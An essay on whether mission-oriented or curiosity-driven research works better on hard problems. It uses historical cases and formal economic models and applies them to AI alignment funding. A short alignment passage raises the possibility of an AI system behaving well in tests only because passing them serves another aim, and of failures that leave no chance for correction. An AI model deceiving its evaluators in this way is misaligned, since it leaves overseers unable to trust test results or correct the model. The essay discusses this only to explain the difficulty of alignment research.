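# Mission-oriented and curiosity-driven research on hard unsolved problems: the evidence and what it means for AI alignment

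## Two ways to organize research and how to compare them

In mission-oriented research, a funder or organization sets the goal and judges the work by progress toward it. In curiosity-driven research, also called investigator-led research, the investigators choose the questions. Governments fund both. For example, they run space agencies to build rockets, and they give university physicists grants to study questions the physicists thought of. Scientists and economists have argued since at least the 1930s over which approach works better on hard unsolved problems. Funders of research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, now face the same choice.

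### Four decisions

The labels "mission-oriented" and "curiosity-driven" each cover four decisions: who chooses the problem, who chooses the method, who decides when to stop, and how the results are judged. In their pure forms, the two modes differ on all four.

| Decision | Mission-oriented | Curiosity-driven |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | The funder or organization chooses | The investigator chooses |
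| Method | Program managers choose | The investigator chooses |
| Stopping | Managers stop when the work hits the target or the money runs out | The investigator stops when the question no longer looks promising |
| Judging | Managers measure progress toward a preset target | Other scientists assess the work |

The economist Foray, in *The Public Research System and the Issue of Directionality*, finds something close to these pure forms in government laboratories and universities. In government laboratories, the state decides what knowledge to produce and how much, and a mission succeeds if it meets its target. University scientists choose their own targets and earn their salaries by teaching, though granting agencies can favor some areas. Other scientists then judge the results. The chemist Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, listed their criteria: plausibility, scientific value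 (accuracy, importance to the wider system of knowledge, and the interest of the subject) and originality. No scientist can judge more than a small part of science, so Polanyi argued that common standards spread through overlapping specialties, with researchers vouching for work in neighboring fields.

Real programs mix the columns, for example in the choice of problem. The British Air Ministry got radar because its researchers replaced the problem it had set with a better one. In 1935 the ministry offered a thousand pounds for a "death ray" that could kill a sheep at a hundred yards. Mills and Mills (2020) recount in *The Science Before the War* how the radio engineer Robert Watson-Watt asked a junior colleague, Arnold Wilkins, to calculate the energy such a weapon would need, which turned out to be hopelessly large. But Wilkins had once heard postal workers complain that passing aircraft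 disturbed their radio transmissions, and he suggested bouncing radio waves off aircraft to locate them.

During the war, the US government coordinated work on penicillin without choosing the methods. Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research office, credited this coordination with getting the drug to the troops in time. He added in *Science—the Endless Frontier* (Bush, 1945) that the government did not dictate how any cooperating institution did its work. With COVID-19 vaccines the goal was public and urgent, but Foray describes companies, start-ups, universities and public agencies as both competing and coordinating. In a race like that, each competitor decides when to drop a candidate, and no single manager can call off the search.

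The same research can also be judged by both scientific and commercial standards. Irving Langmuir became fascinated by the surfaces of electronic components that General Electric manufactured. The political scientist Stokes points out in *Completing the Bush Model* that Langmuir's research on them earned him a Nobel Prize and laid the basis for patents that protected the company's market for years.

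### Why "mission-oriented" does not mean "applied"

Bush wrote that basic research "is performed without thought of practical ends". Stokes thought this sentence had done a lot of damage, because readers took it to mean that the more research aims at understanding, the less it can aim at usefulness. Louis Pasteur is a counterexample, because he developed a new branch of science while working on spoilage in milk and wine, anthrax in sheep and rabies in people.

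Stokes therefore asked two separate questions about any piece of research. Does it seek fundamental understanding? Do considerations of use inspire it? The answers give a grid of four cells:

- **Understanding only.** Niels Bohr looked for a model of the atom with no immediate use in mind.
- **Use only.** Thomas Edison once noticed a strange effect in a heated filament, wrote it in a notebook and went back to electric lighting. Following it up might have led to the electron.
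- **Both.** This is "Pasteur's quadrant", or use-inspired basic research.
- **Neither.** Stokes left this cell without a name. Klahr (2019), in *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur’s Quadrant*, quotes Stokes's example, the systematic recording of bird markings that went into a field guide.

Klahr also complains, with some justice, that later authors treat Pasteur's quadrant as the best place to be. Stokes never ranked the cells.

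The grid sorts research by motive and leaves open who should set the goal. In *Grand Challenges, Pasteur's Quadrant, and the Knowledge Problem*, the management scholar Foss accuses advocates of missions of overlooking this. Foss argues that useful problems can inspire discoveries, but it doesn't follow that a ministry can pick which problems will. A mission may also need a great deal of basic research. The inventors of the transistor had a practical goal but, according to the essay *Pasteur's quadrant*, had to stop engineering several times to advance the theory of matter. So "applied" describes what research is for, while "mission-oriented" describes who set the goal and how they judge the work.

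Foss attributes Pasteur's success to the freedom to follow an inquiry wherever it led, but the essay on the transistor describes him starting with the task of improving the processes of French wine, beer and vinegar makers. Both accounts can be true if other people supplied the problem and Pasteur chose the method and the next question.

### The dispute over planning science

The British physicist J. D. Bernal made the most ambitious case for steering science. In *The Social Function of Science*, Bernal (1938) argued that hunger and much disease persisted only because political and economic systems were out of date, and that a well-funded scientific drive could probably remove evils that still looked incurable. Tribune's *When Science Met Socialism* (2020) places Bernal among the radicals who believed that only socialist planning could put science to good social use. But Bernal's essay doesn't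 propose a way to run a laboratory, and it describes scientists as surprisingly free in their work: "Not orders, but advice, determine action." Other British scientists took up the cause, encouraged by reports of successful planning in the Soviet Union. Fehér attributes part of their enthusiasm to illusions about what Soviet planning had achieved.

Polanyi thought this aim was impossible, and argued by analogy with a jigsaw puzzle. Suppose many helpers must finish a giant puzzle quickly. Dividing the pieces among them fails, since few of the pieces in any one pile fit together. Giving everyone a full set to work on separately is hardly better than having one good person do it alone. The helpers can finish quickly if they all work on the same puzzle in sight of one another, because each piece someone places shows the others what they can try next. If one person directed them all, the team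 would be limited to what that person could see. Polanyi thought science works the same way, with scientists following one another's progress through publications.

Polanyi wrote that "you can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," and he illustrated this with a story. In January 1945, he and Bertrand Russell were on the BBC panel programme *Brains Trust* when they were asked what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, though the atomic bomb was only months away. Polanyi argued that if they could not foresee a use after forty years, Einstein could hardly have aimed at one.

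The jigsaw analogy is a good argument about science as a whole but a weaker one about any particular problem. It depends on everyone being able to see at once whether a piece fits. It also starts with a given puzzle, while funders often have to choose which puzzle to work on. Polanyi explicitly excluded the large amount of research done in industrial and government laboratories, and he allowed that scientists may turn to public tasks in an emergency. The relativity story is hard to count as evidence against directed research, because it ends with a directed program using undirected science.

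Bush held a position between the two, though people often remember only his case for basic research. He argued that nobody can predict what one basic investigation will yield, but that some fraction of them is statistically certain to prove useful. He attributed the rapid wartime advances in medicine to a backlog of earlier basic research. Government should therefore, in his view, fund universities and research institutes and leave them in control of the method and scope of their work. The same report concedes that government initiative can bring a new treatment to patients sooner once somebody has discovered it.

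Mills and Mills use the history of the computer to support Bush's claim that curiosity-driven research leads to new technology. George Boole published an algebra of logic in 1847 with no machine in mind, and in 1937 Claude Shannon showed that it described electrical switching circuits. Mills and Mills also report that Daniel Sarewitz called Bush's claim a "bald-faced but beautiful lie".

The economist Mariana Mazzucato has made the most influential recent case for missions, using the Apollo moon program as the model. Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula (2024), in *Moonshots and the New Industrial Policy*, a collection of essays against the idea, quote Mazzucato's argument that only governments can underwrite investment on the scale that decarbonization requires, coordinate the many parties involved and share the costs fairly. These missions go well beyond research. Foray notes that they often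 require consumers and markets to change, whereas Apollo needed engineers to build things. A climate mission could fail because people didn't change how they heat their homes, and we would learn very little from that failure about how to organize research.

### What "outperform" could mean

One mode can outperform the other in several ways. It might be more likely to solve the problem at all, solve it sooner, solve it for less money, or produce more useful by-products. A mode that does better on one of these measures may do worse on another. If one program would solve a problem in four years for $3 billion and another would take ten years and $500 million, most governments would choose the faster one in a war. In peacetime they might well prefer the cheaper one and spend the difference on five more problems.

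How successful Apollo looks depends on the measure. It met its target of putting people on the moon by its deadline, but it looks much less impressive as a source of by-products. Foray cites work by Kantor and Whalley, who found that Apollo spending raised local economic activity about as much as ordinary government spending does, and found no evidence that technology spread from contractors to neighboring firms.

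Even with a measure fixed, famous successes prove little, for three reasons.

One problem with the comparison is selection bias. People remember Apollo because it worked. In 1971 President Nixon called for the same kind of concentrated effort against cancer that had split the atom and reached the moon. Henrekson and colleagues write that the resulting campaign fell far short of its aspirations. Any estimate of how often missions succeed must include such cases, along with the missions nobody remembers.

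Money also complicates the comparison, because missions tend to have larger budgets and more staff than ordinary research. Bush reports that the search for better malaria drugs had moved at a moderate pace for years until wartime government support accelerated it enormously. That support brought both coordination and resources, so we can't tell from this episode which of them sped up the search.

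Comparing the two approaches is also hard because we can't observe what the same people and money would have produced if organized the other way. Foray calls any mission a highly selected episode with no obvious counterfactual. Foss adds that we can see what a successful program produced but not what its researchers would have discovered elsewhere. The closest we have to a fair comparison comes from funders that ran both kinds of competition side by side, as the US Air Force did.

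The selection problem is the main objection raised by critics of the "mission economy". In an endorsement of the volume by Henrekson and colleagues, the strategy scholar Rajshree Agarwal writes that the mission economy's proponents rely on "extreme outlier success cases" or on misdescribed government programs. This seems right as a criticism of arguing from Apollo, but defenders of free inquiry pick their cases the same way. Boole's algebra is also an outlier, and nobody lists the nineteenth-century treatises on logic that led to no machine. The critics' own list of failures includes Brazilian shipbuilding, foreign aid and an American campaign to end homelessness. Those may be fair tests of industrial and social policy, but they are poor evidence about research on unsolved scientific problems.

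### Three conditions that may decide the matter

If neither mode wins everywhere, the useful question is when each one does. Three properties of a problem look likely to matter.

**Problem maturity** is how far existing theory and methods show what a solution would consist of. In *Mission-led funding is mission impossible*, the biologist Ganley uses a similar idea to argue against New Zealand's 2026 plan to organize science funding around four missions. Ganley separates an exploratory phase, which produces new understanding, from a development phase, which turns that understanding into a product, and argues that missions suit development but do badly at exploration. One early breakthrough in understanding cancer came from yeast, which has the same "brakes" on growth as human cells but cannot get cancer, so a cancer mission would probably not have started there.

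Gernot Böhme, Wolfgang van den Daele and Wolfgang Krohn had worked out a more general version in the 1970s, which they called the "finalization" of science, from the Latin *finis*, a goal or end. The collection *Finalization in Science* (1983) presents the thesis, which set off a bitter debate in Germany. It holds that sciences tend toward "closed theories", which are stable and relatively complete, and which only a major change to the whole structure could improve. Engineers, for example, use Newton's mechanics to design bridges without expecting to revise it. On this view, until a science has such a theory, its own open questions have to determine what comes next. Once the theory is mature, society can reasonably set the direction, and outside purposes can guide even the further development of theory.

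This would settle the disagreement between Bernal and Polanyi by making each right about a different stage of science. But it has two difficulties. First, someone has to recognize that a theory is complete, and it is not obvious that any interesting theory ever is. Second, the practical problems of farmers and winemakers shaped Pasteur's work in microbiology when the field barely had a theory to complete. It is probably better to treat maturity as a matter of degree, which makes steering research safer but isn't strictly necessary for it.

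**Measurability** is how well an agreed test can show whether work has come closer to the goal. Foss stresses that Apollo had a clear test, whereas people disagree about what would count as success for sustainability or equality. A clear test doesn't guarantee success, though. The Air Ministry's goal of a dead sheep was easy to measure, but nobody knew how to reach it.

A **feedback loop** is the cycle of trying something, learning whether it worked and changing course. Wilkins's calculation ruled out the death ray before anyone had built one, so the ministry could spend its money on radar instead. When feedback takes decades, a manager can keep a program on the wrong course for most of a career.

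AI alignment looks difficult on all three. No mature theory shows what a solution would consist of. Good behavior in a test is ambiguous, because a system might have the aims its developers intended or might behave well because passing the test serves some other aim. Researchers can get quick results on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for alignment, but they do not know how closely success on these tasks corresponds to success at alignment. The failures that worry them most would involve systems more capable than any they can now study, and might leave no chance to correct them.

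## Formal models of when to direct researchers

Bernal and Polanyi argued in general terms about planning science. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have since built small mathematical models to work out when it helps to tell researchers what to do, how to reward them and how much they should communicate with one another. The models leave out most of what goes on in a laboratory, but they are useful because every assumption is explicit, so anyone can change one and see how the answer changes.

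### When direction is worth its price

*Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) compares a university with a private firm. In the model, the essential difference is that university scientists have the right to choose their own projects and methods, while a firm's owner has the right to choose for its scientists. The algebra would be the same for a government laboratory whose managers can give orders.

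The argument depends on a difference in pay, because scientists like choosing their own work and will accept lower wages in return. Suppose a line of research has ten stages and yields a drug worth $10 billion only if all ten succeed. At the last stage, salaries are tiny compared with the payoff, so it is worth paying more to make sure everyone works on the drug. At the first stage, a success might leave only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the other nine stages work out, so it is worth about $10 million. If directed scientists cost $200,000 a year and those who choose their own work cost $100,000, it may be better to hire the latter and accept that some will work on something else.

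In the model, an idea has to pass through k stages to become a product worth V. At each stage a scientist can follow a "practical" strategy, which succeeds with probability p, or an "alternative" strategy, which does not advance this line of research. The scientist prefers the practical strategy with probability α. A free scientist earns a wage R and follows whichever strategy they prefer. A directed scientist always follows the practical strategy, and suffers a disutility z when they would have preferred the alternative, which happens with probability 1 − α. Directed scientists therefore ask for a wage of R + (1 − α)z.

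With one scientist at the last stage, the expected values are:

- **Directed:** pV − R − (1 − α)z
- **Free:** αpV − R

Direction is better when (1 − α)pV is greater than (1 − α)z. The factor 1 − α cancels, which leaves pV > z. At an earlier stage i, the prize for success is the value of reaching the next stage, written Πᵢ₊₁, so the general rule is to direct when

pΠᵢ₊₁ > z.

α drops out because two effects cancel exactly in this model. Directing scientists who rarely choose the useful line produces a larger gain, but those scientists also demand higher pay to accept direction.

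In an example with three stages, each stage succeeds with probability 0.5, the final value is 100, the wage is 1, the premium for direction is 5, and a free scientist takes the useful line with probability α = 0.6. The premium is (1 − α)z, so z is 12.5. We have to work backward from the last stage because the value of each stage depends on the one after it.

| Stage | Directed | Free | Better choice |
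|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (last) | 0.5 × 100 − 6 = 44 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 − 1 = 29 | Direct |
| 2 | 0.5 × 44 − 6 = 16 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 44 − 1 = 12.2 | Direct |
| 1 (first) | 0.5 × 16 − 6 = 2 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 16 − 1 = 3.8 | Leave free |

The rule gives the same answer. From last stage to first, pΠᵢ₊₁ is 50, 22 and 8, and only the 8 falls below 12.5.

In this example, freedom is the better choice for the first stage only because it costs less. A program directed from start to finish would have a 12.5 percent chance of delivering the product and an expected wage bill of 10.5, against 7.5 percent and 3.7 for a program that starts free. So a funder with plenty of money who cares only about getting the problem solved should direct every stage. So should a funder who values the solution at more than 136, because above that value direction is better in the first stage too.

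A longer line of research can be worth starting only if its first researchers are free. Suppose we add a fourth stage in front of the other three. Leaving the new stage free gives a value of 0.14, while directing it gives a loss of 4.1. Aghion and colleagues prove that any line with enough stages loses money if managers direct it from the start. They also prove that it never pays to go from direction back to freedom along a single line, even if some later stage is unusually hard. If a later stage is nearly hopeless, reaching it isn't worth much, which lowers the value of directing the stages before it.

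Freedom can also raise the chance of success when the number of scientists can vary. In the paper's example, research has eight stages, and each scientist on the useful line has an independent 10 percent chance of success at each stage. The best plan gives scientists freedom in the first three stages and has a 7.8 percent chance of reaching the end. If a firm takes over after the first stage, the chance falls to 4.4 percent. The firm's scientists are expensive, so it hires only about two for the second stage and has a 20 percent chance of completing it, while a university would have a 50 percent chance. The example exaggerates the benefit of freedom, because scientists with freedom cost nothing in it and the university can hire an infinite number. But it seems right that more attempts are made when researchers are cheaper.

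In the model so far, a free scientist who leaves the useful line achieves nothing. Aghion and colleagues also consider the case where these detours sometimes open new lines of research. The expected value of the new lines is then added to z on the right-hand side of the rule. If a detour in the three-stage example had a one-in-ten chance of opening a line worth 100, the threshold would rise from 12.5 to 22.5, and the second stage should be free as well.

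The paper cites a study by Scott Stern of biologists with several job offers, which suggests a premium of roughly 20 to 30 percent of salary, far below the five times the wage used in the three-stage example. The difference matters a lot because freedom can only be the better choice at a stage worth funding if αz > R. With a premium of 25 percent, free scientists would have to pick the useful line more than 80 percent of the time. Aghion and colleagues reply that Stern's method can only capture scientists willing to consider both kinds of job, and that some people wouldn't work under direction at any wage. They add that firms also have to pay supervisors. Both points are fair, but the paper doesn't estimate how much they add to the premium.

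For an unsolved problem, the most doubtful assumption is that the manager knows which line of research is useful. One version of the model relaxes this a little. Managers have to spend effort to become informed, and those who stay uninformed let the scientist choose, but a manager who directs is still never wrong about which line is useful. Suppose instead that the manager picks the useful line with probability q and still has to pay the premium of 5. In the three-stage example, direction is then better in the last stage only if q is above 0.7, and in the second only if q is above about 0.87. In the first stage, it is worse even if the manager is always right. These thresholds don't look demanding for the final engineering of a drug, but they are very demanding in a field like AI alignment, where researchers disagree about which lines are useful at all.

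### Rewarding exploration

A funder who chooses the goal still has to decide how to reward the people working on it. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) considers a researcher who, over two periods, can use a familiar method, try a new one, or shirk. The funder sees only successes and failures, and cannot tell which method produced them.

Suppose the familiar method works half the time, while the new one is equally likely to work 80 percent of the time or never. The new method then has a 40 percent chance of success on the first try. Using the familiar method twice gives one success on average. Exploring means trying the new method first, then keeping it if it works and returning to the familiar one if it fails. This gives 0.4 + 0.32 + 0.3 = 1.02 successes on average, so exploration is slightly better, even though it is more likely to begin with a failure.

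A bonus for early success would therefore push the researcher toward the familiar method. The best contract for exploration pays nothing for success in the first period. It rewards two successes in a row, which an explorer achieves 32 percent of the time and a user of the familiar method only 25 percent. It also pays for a success that follows a failure, to give the researcher a reason to keep working. Someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails. Manso finds that for radical exploration, where an early failure is better evidence of having explored than two successes are, the best contract can even pay for the failure itself.

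If the funder can't credibly commit to a contract longer than one period, getting researchers to explore costs more, and in some cases no series of short contracts can do it. The threat of dismissal discourages shirking, but it also makes the safe method more attractive.

Exploration also requires feedback, because tolerating failure only helps if the researcher learns whether the new method worked before deciding whether to keep it. In the example above, using the new method twice regardless of the result gives only 0.8 successes, which is worse than never trying it.

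People may also doubt that failure is really welcome. Manso recounts that Bank of America set up a team to test new services in 25 branches and told it to aim for a 30 percent failure rate. Only 10 percent of the experiments failed in the first year. The team's leader said it was still trying to win acceptance from the rest of the bank and wouldn't get it if it failed too often. Top executives considered raising the target to 40 percent.

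Manso's contract doesn't depend on the researcher choosing the goal. A mission with a ten-year budget and patient managers could offer it, while a university scientist on short renewable grants may work under nearly the opposite terms. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso have tested the idea on biologists.

### Measured and unmeasured work

In Manso's model, the funder can count successes, but in much research, part of the work has no good measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

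In the formal version, a homeowner hires a building contractor and can measure whether the job is finished on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. The contractor will do a certain amount of work without any bonus and doesn't mind how it is divided between speed and quality, so for a fixed fee the contractor will divide it however the homeowner asks. If there is any bonus for finishing on time, however small, every hour spent on quality costs the contractor money, so all the effort goes into speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worthless without some attention to quality, so the best contract is a fixed fee with no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

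The result is this extreme because effort moves freely between the two tasks in the model. Real people usually have some preference about how they spend their time, so a small bonus would shift only part of it. The paper also gives a more general formula, which compares the value of an extra hour on the measured task with the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. Suppose each extra hour of measured work displaces half an hour of unmeasured work, and an hour of unmeasured work is worth three times as much. Then each extra hour of measured work adds 1 unit of value and loses 1.5, so the funder should if anything discourage it. If doing one task makes the other easier, the funder should instead reward the measured task more strongly.

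This is one way to explain Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Before anyone pays for test scores, high scores are a reasonable sign of good teaching, since good teachers tend to produce them along with everything else. Once pay depends on the scores, a teacher can raise them by dropping everything the test doesn't cover. A teacher can also give students the answers, and then the scores no longer measure even the basic skills. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught doing this on a state test in 1989 to improve her own performance rating.

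Research organizations face the same problem when they reward publications, citations or benchmark scores. A scientist who gets a bonus for raising a benchmark score has little reason to spend a month finding out whether the benchmark measures the right thing. Interpretability researchers have the same problem with their proxy tasks.

When research results are hard to measure, a funder has reason to avoid paying by results, but it can still choose the problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when an employer can't measure performance on the main job, it should offer weak bonuses but restrict outside activities more tightly, because those would otherwise draw effort away. They also recommend dividing jobs so that one person does the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another does the rest. A laboratory could, for example, pay engineers for meeting specifications and give scientists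 a flat salary and one problem to work on.

### Searching without a goal

In Manso's model the researcher knows what the new method is, but on a hard unsolved problem often nobody does. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, argue that ambitious goals are then poor guides, because "most ambitious objectives do not illuminate a path to themselves." The steps that lead to a solution may not look like progress toward it, so a search that rewards only visible progress would discard them.

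The two researchers tested this with simulated robots in mazes. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly copies the highest-scoring ones with random changes. Each candidate was a small neural network that steered a robot. One version scored robots by how close they ended up to the exit. A second, called novelty search, scored them by how far they ended up from the places where other robots had stopped. To check whether novelty search was just wandering at random, they also ran a version with random scores.

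They designed the mazes to be deceptive, with dead ends that came close to the exit. A robot stuck in a dead end scored well for closeness, but its descendants had to move away from the exit before they could reach it. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the exit.

| Maze | Rewarding novelty | Rewarding closeness | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
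| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not reported |

On the medium maze, novelty search tried an average of 18,274 robots before finding a solution, while rewarding closeness to the goal took about three times as many (56,334). On the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than assigning scores at random.

Novelty search failed in 95 of 100 runs when two of the maze's outer walls were removed. A robot could then always reach somewhere new by driving into the empty space outside, so it could collect rewards without learning anything about the maze. Rewarding closeness to the goal did just as badly, so this result is not a reason to reward closeness instead.

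Other researchers found that selecting for novelty alone gave no advantage over selecting for performance on a task with many more possible solutions than a maze. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) covers a wider range of mazes. Novelty search beat goal-directed search in only 40 percent of them, and a related method, surprise search, beat it in 56 percent. On easy mazes, all the methods did about equally well. Dropping the goal helped on hard mazes, but the ones that goal-directed search failed on were also harder for the other two methods.

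Novelty seems to help less in newer work that uses language models to propose the changes in each generation. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) compares many such searches and finds that the novelty of the proposals did not predict the quality of the final result. The best searches made frequent small improvements. In *SCOPE* (2026), a method for search problems with many possible combinations, candidates must pass a quality threshold before they get any credit for novelty, because otherwise the search could fill up with novel but useless candidates. Peer review for curiosity-driven grants works a little like this, since reviewers look for both originality and competence.

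I think the maze results give narrower support for letting scientists follow their curiosity than is often claimed. The experimenters chose to judge novelty by the robot's final position, and the goal was to reach a particular position. They also checked every robot against the exit, so the search would stop as soon as one arrived. And a run could try tens of thousands of robots with very little effort. A field that cannot recognize a solution, or that needs years for each attempt, lacks some of these advantages.

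### Sharing results and settling too early

Polanyi's jigsaw helpers did best when everyone could see each piece as it went in. Unlike a jigsaw piece, which either fits or doesn't, an experiment can mislead. The philosopher Zollman shows in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* that when evidence is misleading, sharing all of it can make a community give up on a good idea.

In one example, four medical researchers know an old treatment well but are unsure whether a new one is better. They put the probability that it is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment they think is best, so only the last two test the new one. If the new treatment really is better, but both tests happen to come out slightly against it and all four researchers see both results, their probabilities fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All four now think the new treatment is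 probably not better, so nobody tests it again, and more work on the old one can never reveal the mistake. With these numbers, this happens 16 percent of the time. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only their own result, they would still have put the probability at about 0.56 and run another test.

Zollman simulated larger groups, with 10,000 runs for each network. In some networks the researchers were arranged in a ring and saw only their own and their two neighbors' results, and in others everyone saw all the results. Researchers in rings were more likely to settle on the better treatment, but they took much longer. Zollman also tested every possible network of up to six researchers, and those with fewer connections were generally slower and more reliable.

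The effect is fragile. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, point out that Zollman gave the old treatment a success rate of 0.5 and the new one 0.501. They reran the model with success rates of up to 0.7 for the better treatment, groups of up to 100 researchers and experiments of up to 6,000 trials per round. Limiting communication helped only when there were few researchers, small experiments and almost no difference between the treatments. Otherwise it only slowed the researchers down. This suggests that researchers worried about their field settling on an answer too early should first try larger experiments and keep sharing the results.

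Still, those narrow conditions describe some young fields fairly well, since they may have only a handful of groups, small studies and no clear winner among the approaches. Rosenstock and colleagues also describe Zollman's later result that a community can get the same benefit if its members start with strong opinions that are hard to shift. Such researchers keep testing an idea after others would have dropped it. A funder could do something similar, without hiding anyone's results, by guaranteeing a minority approach several years of funding.

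There is some evidence from people as well as simulations. Stafford's *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)* describes an experiment in which groups looked for the best solution to a problem. Someone found it in 44.1 percent of trials when group members could not communicate, and in 33.3 percent when they could always see one another's solutions. Members who could not communicate did worse on average, because they could not copy a good solution. For an unsolved problem, the best result usually matters more than the average, since one group's solution can be published and used by everyone.

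### The arithmetic of parallel attempts

The isolated groups did better because their members made separate mistakes. If n independent attempts each succeed with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance stays at p however many there are. Aghion and colleagues use both cases in their model.

Most real research lies in between, because different approaches often share an assumption. Suppose the shared assumption has a 50 percent chance of being true. If it is true, each approach has an independent 20 percent chance of success, and if it is false, they all fail. Each approach alone still has a 10 percent chance of success. The table gives the chance that at least one succeeds.

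| Attempts | Independent | One shared assumption | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% | 10% |

If all attempts share an assumption, the chance of success cannot exceed 50 percent, however many attempts there are. Going from ten attempts to twenty adds slightly less than five percentage points. Keeping ten attempts but basing five of them on a different assumption, independent of the first and equally likely to be true, would be better, raising the chance from 45 to 56 percent.

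The choice between freedom and direction also depends on how correlated the scientists' choices are. Aghion and colleagues assume that all the scientists at a given stage prefer the same strategy, so either all of them take the useful line or none do. In the last stage of the three-stage example, one directed scientist was worth 44. Suppose that four free scientists choose independently, each with a 0.6 chance of taking the useful line, and that one scientist on that line is as good as several. The chance that at least one takes it is 97 percent, so their expected value is 0.974 × 50 − 4, or about 44.7. That slightly beats direction, even at the stage where direction had its largest advantage.

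Researchers who choose their own approaches are much more likely to succeed when they disagree with one another. In practice they often read the same papers, compete for the same grants and follow the same fashions, so their choices are less independent than you would expect from their number. A director can do better by assigning teams to approaches that rest on different assumptions. But the director has to know what those assumptions are, and in an immature field the most important ones may have gone unnoticed.

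## Studies that trace inventions back to their research

The formal models need estimates of how likely each kind of research is to succeed. In the 1960s, American government agencies began looking for evidence in the history of finished inventions. Their analysts took a working invention, such as a missile or a drug, and listed the earlier pieces of research it had depended on. They sorted these "events" by what had motivated the researchers and who had paid them. If most events came from work toward a set goal, that looked like evidence for mission-oriented research, whereas a majority from scientists following their own questions supported Bush's case for basic research.

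### Project Hindsight

The US Defense Department ran the largest of these studies to find out what it was getting for its research money. *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) covered 20 weapons and other pieces of equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a howitzer, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. Teams of military and civilian engineers and scientists looked for anything new in each one compared with the previous system built for the same job. For each novelty, they asked the equipment's engineers where the idea had come from, interviewed that source, and repeated the question until they reached the originator. They called a new idea, together with the work that first showed it was feasible, an "event". The teams documented 710 events and estimated that a more thorough search would have found two or three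 times as many.

Chalmers Sherwin, who oversaw the project, and Raymond Isenson, who directed it, published the best-known figures in the journal *Science* in 1967. They classed 91 percent of the events as technology and 9 percent as science. A defense need had motivated nearly 95 percent. Undirected science, done only to understand something, accounted for 0.3 percent, or about two events.

"Defense need" is a loose category, though, and only 61 percent of the events aimed to meet the requirements of a specific system. The scientific work used in the most systems (information theory, inertial guidance, rocket propellants and transistors) was mostly independent of any particular weapon, although the people guiding it knew in detail what problems the design engineers were having. Hindsight's final report also describes important contributions by people outside the circle of recognized experts.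 In the cases the teams sampled, the successful scientist had disagreed with colleagues about which approach was worth pursuing, left the group and found new funding. The report concludes that every field needs several competing sources of funding. So in these cases the military supplied the general problem, but the researchers chose the method, sometimes against their colleagues' advice.

The Defense Department paid for more than 85 percent of the new knowledge used in the weapons. It had spent about $10 billion on science and technology in the period, while industry and other federal agencies had spent about $6 billion. On these figures, the department got more than three times as much useful knowledge per dollar, but the comparison favors the department because "useful" here means used in a weapon. A chemical company's research on better house paint, for example, would count as having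 produced nothing.

The dates of the events show how badly managers can misjudge problem maturity. The department began developing the Bullpup and Lance missiles and the C-141 transport aircraft after receiving assurances that the necessary knowledge already existed, but the tracings showed that it didn't. About 41 percent of the events behind Lance took place after its development had started, and for the second version of Minuteman the figure was 60 percent. Engineers had judged what was feasible by extrapolating from earlier systems, and the more advanced the new system, the further they had to extrapolate. Managers in a younger field, with fewer working systems to learn from, can hardly expect to judge maturity better.

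### TRACES and the length of the window

Hindsight's teams looked only at work done after the Second World War, which kept the project manageable but left out the older physics and chemistry that missile designers of the 1950s relied on. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), a National Science Foundation study carried out by researchers at a Chicago institute, had no such limit. It traced five innovations: magnetic ferrites (ceramic materials used in early computer memories), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (a technique for trapping reactive molecules in a frozen solid so that chemists can study them). Some of the histories go back to the 1850s. The ferrite history starts with crystal chemistry in 1895 and passes through telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism before it reaches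 the computers of the early 1950s.

The researchers sorted events into three classes. Non-mission research sought knowledge without special regard for its use, mission-oriented research sought information for a specific application, and development covered prototypes and engineering design. About 70 percent of the events were non-mission research, which seems to contradict Hindsight.

The non-mission research tended to happen earlier, however. Thirty years before the innovation, 30 percent of the non-mission events and 22 percent of the mission-oriented events had taken place. The figures were 70 and 38 percent at 20 years, and 85 and 62 percent at 10 years.

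We can use these figures to estimate what TRACES would have found if it had looked back only 20 years from each innovation. Out of every 100 events, 70 are non-mission, and we assume for simplicity that the other 30 all had the timing of mission-oriented research. The 20-year window would then contain 21 non-mission events (30 percent of 70) and 18.6 mission-oriented ones (62 percent of 30).

| Period before the innovation | Non-mission events | Mission-oriented events | Mission-oriented share |
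|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| Last 30 years | 49 | 23.4 | 32% |
| Last 20 years | 21 | 18.6 | 47% |
| Last 10 years | 10.5 | 11.4 | 52% |

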